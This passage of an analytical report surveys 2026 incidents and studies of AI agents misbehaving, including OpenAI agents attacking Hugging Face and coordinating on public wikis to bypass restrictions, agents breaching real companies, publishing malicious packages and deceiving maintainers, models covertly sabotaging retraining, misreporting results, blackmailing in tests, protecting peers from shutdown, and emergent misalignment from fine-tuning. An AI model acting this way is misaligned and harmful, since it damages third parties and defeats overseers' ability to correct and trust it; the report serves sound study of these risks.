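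The agents' efforts at concealment were also directed more at the scorer than at people. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries, in which an agent appeared to do one thing while doing another. All the examples the investigators found were small, fairly obvious tests. Agents rarely wrote about hiding from humans, although a few gave malicious files innocent descriptions when they uploaded them to Hugging Face. The false entries are worrying whatever the motive, because human investigators rely on the same transcripts.

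IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems.

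### How much the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions.

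A more serious limitation is that people could not read most of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The copies made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

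The message count is therefore much more reliable than the percentages for motives or the finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people. If a model rated the agents too leniently, they would look more innocent than they were. The investigators could check the examples they quote more easily than they could rule out worse ones.

Their agreement with OpenAI also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, and what happened after 13 July. By then some agents had administrator access to the shared system, and OpenAI reports that they went on to compromise more of its infrastructure.

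### Messages on other people's websites

In September 2026, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on the public internet. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents were apparently working on timed research questions. OpenAI had allowed them to read web pages but not to write on them, and they found a way around this restriction. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways to get past OpenAI's restrictions. On 20 June, one agent posted such a method, and 14 minutes later another reported that it worked.

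Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 names. One agent could have used several names, so this isn't a reliable count of agents. Most of the activity came in one week in June, when the agents made about 13,000 edits by Willison's count. On 19 June an agent noticed that a moderator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that the moderator would reach it last.

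Computers linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' activity collapsed the next day. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI had discovered the board and stopped it. The company said nothing publicly at the time, and its August report on Hugging Face didn't explicitly mention the wiki. The researchers think a different group of agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. If so, agents developed the same habit on at least two kinds of task, one of them unrelated to hacking.

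More sites soon turned up. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported at least 12. According to The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, which carried a Reuters investigation, six groups of investigators each found more than ten, and two counted 18 and 23. The sites included a high-school chemistry wiki and link-shortening services run by two universities. Reuters could not verify every site. The investigators matched user names, strings of text and obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa, which is good circumstantial evidence but leaves room for error. OpenAI replied that it had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack.

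Most of this was closer to spam than to hacking. It matters because of how many agents did it and how long it went on. The first successful post on the German wiki was on 24 May, almost a month before the activity stopped. Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions* reports that Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, read some of the messages and told Reuters that the greatest threat from advanced AI might be "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI". Such swarms resemble the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues had described the year before. The wiki agents show that a group can get around rules meant for individual agents, but not that the group was generally capable, since all they did together was share answers and tricks.

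### Coordination in experiments

OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, days of computing time and training that may have rewarded cheating. It is hard to tell which mattered most. Experimenters can vary these conditions, though their tests are less realistic.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. In one version, several models compete and can email one another. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed fixing prices, and that all three of its competitors agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Nobody had suggested price fixing, but Claude's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which comes close to permission. Claude's cooperation was also limited, as it directed competitors to expensive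 suppliers and kept the cheap ones to itself.

The competitors included a model from OpenAI, so this was coordination between rival developers' systems. It is also the kind of coordination that game theory gives the most reason to expect. Claude showed signs of knowing it was in a simulation, and it might be more careful about breaking competition law in a real business.

*Colosseum*, a study that Nakamura and colleagues published the same month, tests whether some members of a group will conspire against the rest. The researchers gave several AI agents a shared task with a best possible outcome that could be calculated, gave some of the agents a private channel, and measured how far the group fell short of that outcome. Most of the models showed some tendency to collude when they had a secret channel. But many colluded only "on paper", agreeing on a plan in their messages and then not carrying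 it out, so the group's result hardly suffered. Anyone who read only the messages would have overestimated the danger. The Hugging Face incident leaves no such doubt, because the agents broke into the company's servers.

Another 2026 study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* by Potter and colleagues, tests whether models protect other models from being switched off. The researchers gave seven models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tasks in which following instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. In some runs, the models protected the other model without being told to, for example by inflating its score or interfering with the shutdown. They were more likely to do this when the files they could read described a good working history with that model.

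That result is a problem for any company that uses one model to check another. It is weaker evidence of conspiracy, because the protected model did nothing and promised nothing in return. The reason for the behavior is also unclear, since the model might have been imitating loyalty it learned from human writing, without having any aim that would lead it to seek power.

### A warning, or a shared way to cheat?

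Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, calls the Hugging Face incident a major warning shot and fears it could be the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. She feels that this incident was more than halfway from such cases to a full AI takeover.

Cotra's reasoning starts with agents inside an AI company, which could keep themselves running there without the company's knowledge and compromise the systems meant to detect them. The company would go on supplying computing power and training better models, which the agents could recruit into their group. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of the company and of future AI development. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. In late August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable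 of the first step within six months, but she wasn't predicting a takeover by then.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a similar timescale for a different danger. In a September essay quoted by IBTimes UK, he writes that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be an enormous disaster but not by itself an existential one.

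OpenAI's explanation is more mundane. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by means its developers didn't intend, as a common problem in training and testing. It adds that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. The company's investigators found that models became more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses as training went on. If a model succeeded at a task in May after using a message board, training made it more likely to use one again. On this account, the agents had learned that cheating together improved their scores, and were then given a test that many of them could pass only that way.

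The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and for including almost none of the agents' own reasoning in its report. Leaving out that reasoning does make OpenAI's explanation harder to check.

The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | If this was a step towards takeover | If agents learned to cheat together |
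|---|---|---|
| When there is no score to gain | Agents still organise | Agents mostly don't bother |
| When the task ends | They try to keep the group going | The group dissolves |
| Whom they deceive | Increasingly, people | Mainly the scorer |
| If developers fix the tests and the training | Coordination continues, better hidden | Coordination becomes much rarer |

So far the evidence fits the right-hand column better. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and they aimed most of their deception at the scorer. The main coordinator sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face and the test programs, and apparently lost interest when they found none. Some details fit the other column. Agents handed their work on to successors before their time ran out, so the projects outlasted the agents that started them. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted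 the signatures earlier agents had used. The later agents' goals are unknown because the investigation didn't cover that period.

Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, the incident wasn't harmless. About 700 agents attacked a company to improve their test scores, and businesses also give their agents targets that may be impossible to meet honestly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 472* (2026) that when agents invent their own means of communication, they can more easily develop misaligned goals of their own. Cotra argues that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, but could easily have done so if people had been the ones they needed to fool.

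The incidents give much stronger support than anyone had a year earlier to one premise of the takeover argument, that agents can find one another and act together. They also give some support to the premise that people won't notice in time, since OpenAI took weeks to act on what its agents were doing. They give much less support to the premise that agents share a lasting aim that conflicts with what people want. An agent working toward a passing grade had no further use for the group once it got one. To take control and keep it, agents would need an aim that lasted after a task ended and after newer models replaced them, and nobody has shown that the agents of 2026 had one.

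No one has documented systems from rival developers secretly working together outside a test. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, but this doesn't show that agents from different companies cooperated. The German wiki was open to anyone, so another company's agents could have joined in, but the messages there appear to have come only from OpenAI's agents.

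## Do AI systems turn against the people they work for?

An AI agent that misbehaves can harm its user, its developer, or a third party. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a third party, also harmed their developer, OpenAI, when they broke into its systems. Most of the other incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 also harmed third parties. Cases of an agent seriously harming its own user are rare, and most come from simulations.

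An agent has to act knowingly to betray anyone, so harm to a third party isn't always betrayal. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer betrays its developer if it knows the developer wouldn't allow the break-in. If it sincerely believes the computer is part of an exercise, it has made a mistake, though perhaps a reckless one.

### Harm to users

The real cases are mostly small and look like mistakes. In February 2025, a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites, to compare prices. According to the AI Incident Database's *Operator* page, the agent reportedly placed a $31.43 grocery order without the user's consent. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that an agent deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, a safety and alignment director at Meta, although she had told it to check with her before taking any action. The agent ran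 on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions. Nothing suggests that either agent had an aim of its own.

By May 2026, a METR database included 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. In some, the agents tried to avoid detection. Such behaviour seems to be very rare as a share of all use. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarises Anthropic's own monitoring, which found clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002% of Mythos Preview's responses. At that rate, a model that gave a billion responses could be dishonest in up to 2,000 of them, not counting any that the monitoring missed.

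The most serious accusation from a user came in November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude of discarding members' stated preferences about skin tone. He said that Claude had agreed to keep them, but that one of its helper agents then labelled skin tone a protected trait, and another deleted the preferences after a reviewing agent recommended leaving the decision to a human. He also said that Claude reported the deletion as a fix. Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages its users' work.

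The evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. Kozloski had asked a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to look for sabotage, and Neon also summarised the logs he published. Several agents could have caused the same events by passing on a bad rule without checking the original instructions. If the logs are accurate, though, this was worse than a deleted inbox, because Claude told the company that the preferences were still there.

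Experiments have produced much more dramatic behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave 16 models from various developers access to email at fictional companies. The models then learned either that the company might replace them or that its aims conflicted with their assigned goals. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) ("AIs threatened humans and sabotaged tasks in tests") reports that in one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives, so that rate is not an estimate of how often a model would attempt blackmail at work.

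Anthropic has since reported that several newer models never resort to blackmail in the original test. The company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic also acknowledges that the newer models' prior knowledge of the test might have influenced their results. When it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test.

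That result appears in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 study. In one of its new scenarios, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a man who is closing his start-up and wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In some runs the model helped him by altering the records. In another it turned against him, leaking facts from his files to a lawyer and later warning investors, although he had told it to stop. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse in such a situation, not enforce the law themselves. An agent that will expose a guilty user without permission could also expose an innocent one whose accounts it had misread.

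### Harm to developers

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published the study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. It measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases, and training it to reason about rules against deception reduced that to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, which itself made covert actions less common, so the improvement could be smaller in real use.

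Lynch and colleagues tested whether a model would sabotage its developer's research. In their scenario, an AI company is about to retrain a model in a way that would remove its ability to withdraw consent to further training. The agent running the project has objected, and its managers have overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the retraining in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. In one run it made the retraining have no effect, reported that everything had gone normally, and admitted what it had done only when its manager asked direct questions.

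Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of them interfered openly, by pausing the work without permission and telling the team, which is much less dangerous because the managers can reverse it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test, but it covertly sabotaged the work at about the same rate in the other eight. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario partly on Gemini, so its rate cannot be fairly compared with other models' rates. Because there were only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of covert sabotage in this scenario could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

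Another of their experiments concerns models that grade other models. The researchers showed each grader a record in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would help with mass surveillance. The grader only had to report whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was no. The researchers varied what they told the grader about how the company would use the answer:

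| What the grader learned | Wrong answers by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| A "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse | 85.6% |
| Nothing about the effect on training | 27.8% |
| A "yes" would be used to train future models against the behaviour | 16.7% |

The records were identical, so Mythos Preview's answers depended partly on what effect they would have. A stricter definition of following instructions cut its error rate in the first case to 6.7%, mostly because it then declined to give either answer. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen the kind of refusals that Claude models tend to defend.

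Developers rely on such graders to train and monitor other models. A grader that shares another model's objection might conceal that model's sabotage, even if the two never exchanged a message. In a fourth scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence that her company was misreporting a safety test, then helped her word a question to outsiders. Lynch and colleagues found that the models themselves rarely sent confidential information outside the company. The highest rate was 3 runs in 20, for Claude Opus 4.7.

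At least one comparable incident has occurred outside these experiments. On 6 October 2026, a model that OpenAI had assigned to check an evaluation tried to upload fraudulent reports about the results, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată* ("OpenAI reports four incidents with AI agents, including an unauthorised payment"). The motive isn't clear from that article.

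According to Financiarul, another OpenAI agent was working in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and it used outside services for blocked operations even though it knew it wasn't allowed to use the web. That counts as betrayal even if the agent was only trying to finish its task.

### Harm to third parties

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, some of them against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the public can't use the models in that form.

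In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented people to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI considers this its clearest evidence so far of an agent deceiving real people without specific instructions to do so. One agent left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used, which resembles the case of OpenAI's message boards.

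Flaws in the exercise partly explain the agents' behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding the intended limits, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But in other runs, the agent exceeded the limits even though it had the information it needed to succeed within them.

Anthropic also found breaches when it searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model attacked another company, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

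In the third case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number. It eventually found an email service that didn't require one. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

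In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, from January 2026, and OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service while looking for public statistics. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, identifies the service as Medicare's statistics service. Mint reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, personal information or login details.

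In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the websites of several American government agencies (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its task was to create and carry out examples of using web pages, and its instructions did not specifically forbid submitting forms. The tip was classified as spam. Anthropic described the impact of these cases as minimal.

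By then OpenAI's own list had grown to 19 incidents, according to Financiarul. In one, a model found the details of somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a task, reasoning that the owner had probably abandoned the funds or that somebody else would steal them. In another, a model entered an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data, and didn't tell its evaluators. All four newly published cases happened in June, but OpenAI discovered three of them only in August or September.

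Outside any developer's test, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected it. Lynch and colleagues report that the agent then published an attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Here too the agent was trying to get its work accepted, but this time it targeted the person who had rejected it.

### Were the tests to blame?

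A sceptic can reasonably object that researchers designed the experiments to provoke misbehaviour, and that most of the real incidents came from badly set up tests. Anthropic's first search gives the objection some support, since it found six offending runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The company at first called the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it told Congress something similar in a letter that it later walked back.

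But the harm to the 15 systems and the three companies was real, and a badly configured test explains how the models got the opportunity to attack, not why they took it. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw each piece of evidence by itself were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

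Anthropic replayed the AISI incident with Mythos 5 and three other models, starting shortly before the attack on the open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, while the rates for the other models ranged from 0% to 13%. If the faulty test had been the whole explanation, the rates should have been similar. AISI also found that Mythos 5 often continued after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

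The objection does limit how far these results generalise. In its own simulation of the PyPI case, Anthropic found that the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have improved or become better at noticing tests.

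Anthropic points out that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three breaches it studied in depth. That is reassuring for its customers, but staff inside AI companies sometimes run the newest models without those filters. One of Anthropic's experimental monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the PyPI attack because it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning and classified the systems as simulated.

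### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. In the first, Anthropic (2025) concluded that its models as of that summer posed no significant risk of this kind. The assessment excluded disasters in which malicious humans play the central part, so it covered roughly what this report calls loss of control.

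In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", but higher than for earlier models, according to a quotation on the website of the security firm Penligent. Anthropic also called the model its best-aligned yet. Both statements can be true because the model was more capable and people gave it more freedom to act. If a new model were half as likely to misbehave on each task but people gave it ten times as many tasks, it would misbehave five times as often.

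METR reviewed several of these reports at the company's invitation. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. In May, METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported a separate conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the same model automating research was very low.

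The most recent review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covers the company's August report, written after the first breaches had come to light. The blogger thezvi describes the review as questioning Anthropic's methods while agreeing that the risk is low. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The review is an outside check on Anthropic's reasoning, but not an independent investigation of its models.

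The incidents are compatible with a low rating, because breaking into a few companies is very far from a catastrophe. But they weaken confidence in the tests behind the ratings. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could misbehave this badly.

### Overeager or hostile?

Nearly all the real incidents fit the simple explanation that the agent was determined to finish its task and gave too little weight to rules or to other people. In its four breaches, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned one and no attempt to avoid oversight. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A model with a settled aim of harming people or escaping control would have no reason to respond to such clues, unless it was hiding that aim.

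That exception is hard to rule out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a model with a hidden aim to a disloyal employee who passes every security check and does valuable work. By the survey's definition, such a model behaves well in all tests before release, so those tests can't reveal it. Nor is good behaviour in tests evidence that a model has a hidden aim. Reading a model's reasoning only partly solves the problem. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an episode in training in which a model worked out internally how to hide its actions from a grader but wrote none of this in its notes.

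Behaviour that no longer helps with the task, or that serves the same aim across unrelated tasks, would be better evidence that the aim is settled. There are a few hints of the first kind. The OpenAI agent that got around its internet ban kept developing its method after it had found another way to answer, and even after the task was over. In a simulated shutdown by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly kept a copy of its memory files after its operator had told it to remove the public one. The OpenAI example is a single case, and the Gemini example comes from a scenario designed to find such behaviour.

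The grading experiment comes closest to the second. Several Claude models gave false answers to protect the same kind of refusal, in records about different subjects. They were protecting a reluctance to help with things like mass surveillance, and many people would want an AI to have that reluctance. But a model that will deceive its developer to preserve good values might do the same to preserve bad ones, which would make them harder for the developer to correct.

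The distinction matters for existential risk because a takeover has to last. An overeager agent breaks rules only for as long as its task requires, and many such agents would break them for different purposes. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the alarm, and by then none of the agents had tried to attack AISI's systems. Agents with a shared, lasting aim could combine the money, accounts and access each had gained, and would have a reason to prevent anyone from shutting them down.

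Overeagerness could still become more dangerous as tasks get longer. An agent with an hour to find a hidden file has little use for money or for staying in operation after the hour is up, but one told to keep a company profitable indefinitely would always have a use for both, and being switched off would mean failing at its task. If it were as reckless as Mythos 5 and much more capable, it might resist its owners while pursuing only the aim they gave it.

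## Where do misuse and loss of control meet?

Adding the risk from misuse to the risk from loss of control gives the right total only if every possible catastrophe is counted exactly once. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 3% from misuse and 5% from loss of control, and that both figures include the same 1% chance that a malicious person starts something nobody can stop. The total is then 7%, not 8%. If one forecaster instead estimates misuse and another estimates loss of control, and each assumes the other has counted that case, their estimates will be 2% and 4%, and the sum of 6% will be too low.

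The second mistake is easy to make. Anthropic's first assessment of its own models left out malicious humans, and tests of misuse mostly measure how much a model helps a person rather than what it might do after that person loses control of it.

### An agent that nobody can call back

Bengio (2023) argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for somebody to build one deliberately. He defines a rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. He reasons that human brains are biological machines, so computers can in principle learn as well as people do. They would then surpass people, because an AI system can copy itself and pool what its copies learn. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. He concludes that there will eventually be a method for building a superintelligent system that pursues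 whatever goal its owner chooses, and that if the method is public, a single genocidal person could use it to create a rogue AI.

Bengio writes that hatred and delusion have always driven a few people to violence, but those people have lacked the means to threaten humanity. Even a nuclear bomb takes a lot of money and expertise to build, and it destroys only one city or region. When he wrote this, he thought AI could not yet carry out a genocidal instruction.

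A capable enough agent could go after the survivors of an attack even if the attacker was dead or stranded. It would also have a hostile aim, because its owner would have given it one. The claim that an AI would develop such an aim on its own is the part of the takeover argument with the least evidence.

This makes it hard to be confident both that AI takeover is a serious danger and that individual misuse is a negligible one. Someone who thinks no AI system could hold power against human resistance can dismiss the released agent too, but anyone who thinks a system could do so has to explain why it couldn't do it on a malicious person's orders. A partial answer is that the released agent would start with one person's money and computers, and would face stronger models working for companies and governments. A misaligned system inside an AI company might start with the company's best model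 and all its hardware. The released agent is therefore less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but many more people could try.

The person who released the agent is to blame for the disaster, perhaps along with whoever published a model capable of causing it. If the agent carries out its orders, the disaster counts as misuse, even if that person later tells it to stop, provided he had told it to ignore such requests. If he told it to bring down one government and it set out to control all of them, the disaster also counts as loss of control. Bengio points out that almost anyone could give a system a destructive goal in ordinary language, and that the system might interpret the goal imperfectly.

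### Retraining that makes a model hostile

A person who retrains a model for one harmful purpose can end up with a model that is hostile in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on insecure code. The training set paired 6,000 requests for help with Python programs with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

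Betley and colleagues then asked the model about other subjects. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues did not find the effect when the users in the training set asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered and not just its flaws.

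Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same thing outside programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, then tested it with 44 questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice in the same fields did not have this effect. The effect was slightly stronger with subtly wrong advice than with absurdly wrong advice.

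Removing a model's safeguards is not enough to make it broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It became broadly misaligned only after training on wrong answers. A person who retrains an unrestricted model to be better at causing harm might also make it broadly misaligned.

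The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that harmful training strengthens the bad ones. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for ones that became more active after the harmful training. One corresponded to what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the web pages most closely connected with such features contained stories about villains and domination.

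Another explanation is that "behave badly" is easier to learn than "behave badly only when writing code". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to give risky financial advice without also making it hostile in general. They varied how fast the model learned over the course of training, but none of the changes made a meaningful difference.

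Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that such repairs can hide the problem. Even after 10,000 harmless examples, models trained on insecure code could be misaligned when a question contained cues that resembled the code. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip, so a developer who tested only the first question would have judged it safe.

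Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a small open-weight model gave aligned answers over 95% of the time before it was trained on wrong advice, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterward. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as much more brittle than earlier work implied. Models in its experiments seemed to recover almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the training answers. Domingues and colleagues add that the measured rates vary with the questions chosen and the AI model that grades the answers, and that some studies may mistake a loss of ability for misalignment.

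These rates also measure what models write in reply to questions, which is very different from carrying out a plan. In the test closest to ordinary development work, Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

If a criminal retrains a model to write malicious software and it also starts acting against him, he is to blame for the retraining, but the result counts as loss of control because he never chose to make the model hostile more broadly. A company could cause the same result without malice by training a model on carelessly chosen data. If the criminal published the retrained model, the problem could spread beyond his own computer, since everyone who ran it would be running a copy with the same hostile tendencies.

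### Groups of agents that follow orders

People can also direct groups of agents to do harm. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious ones, all AI agents. They told each malicious agent that it belonged to a group whose objective was to spread misinformation. In a similar simulation of an online shop, malicious agents used tricks such as fake reviews to sell fraudulent products.

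In one version, a leader assigned tasks to the group. In the other, the agents had no leader but could recognise each other's posts and learn from each other's experience. The leaderless groups did more harm in both settings. Their misinformation got more likes and reposts, and their shops made higher profits. Ren and colleagues think this is because agents without a leader tried a wider range of tactics.

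The number of malicious agents also mattered. With total malicious activity held constant, a single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, while groups of more than ten increased it significantly.

The groups also adapted when the researchers tried to stop them. After the platform put warning labels on their posts, the agents wrote more new posts and worded them more carefully. When a detector began banning malicious agents, the remaining ones imitated ordinary users, and the detector's accuracy fell from about 95% in the second round of checks to 91% in the tenth. The labels still worked well, but in the simulation they covered every malicious post, which no real platform could achieve.

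The person who gives the order is to blame, and the harm counts as misuse. The agents were following instructions, so the study is not evidence that agents would choose such aims themselves. It does show that a group of agents can be hard to stop even without a leader, as the Hugging Face attack also suggested.

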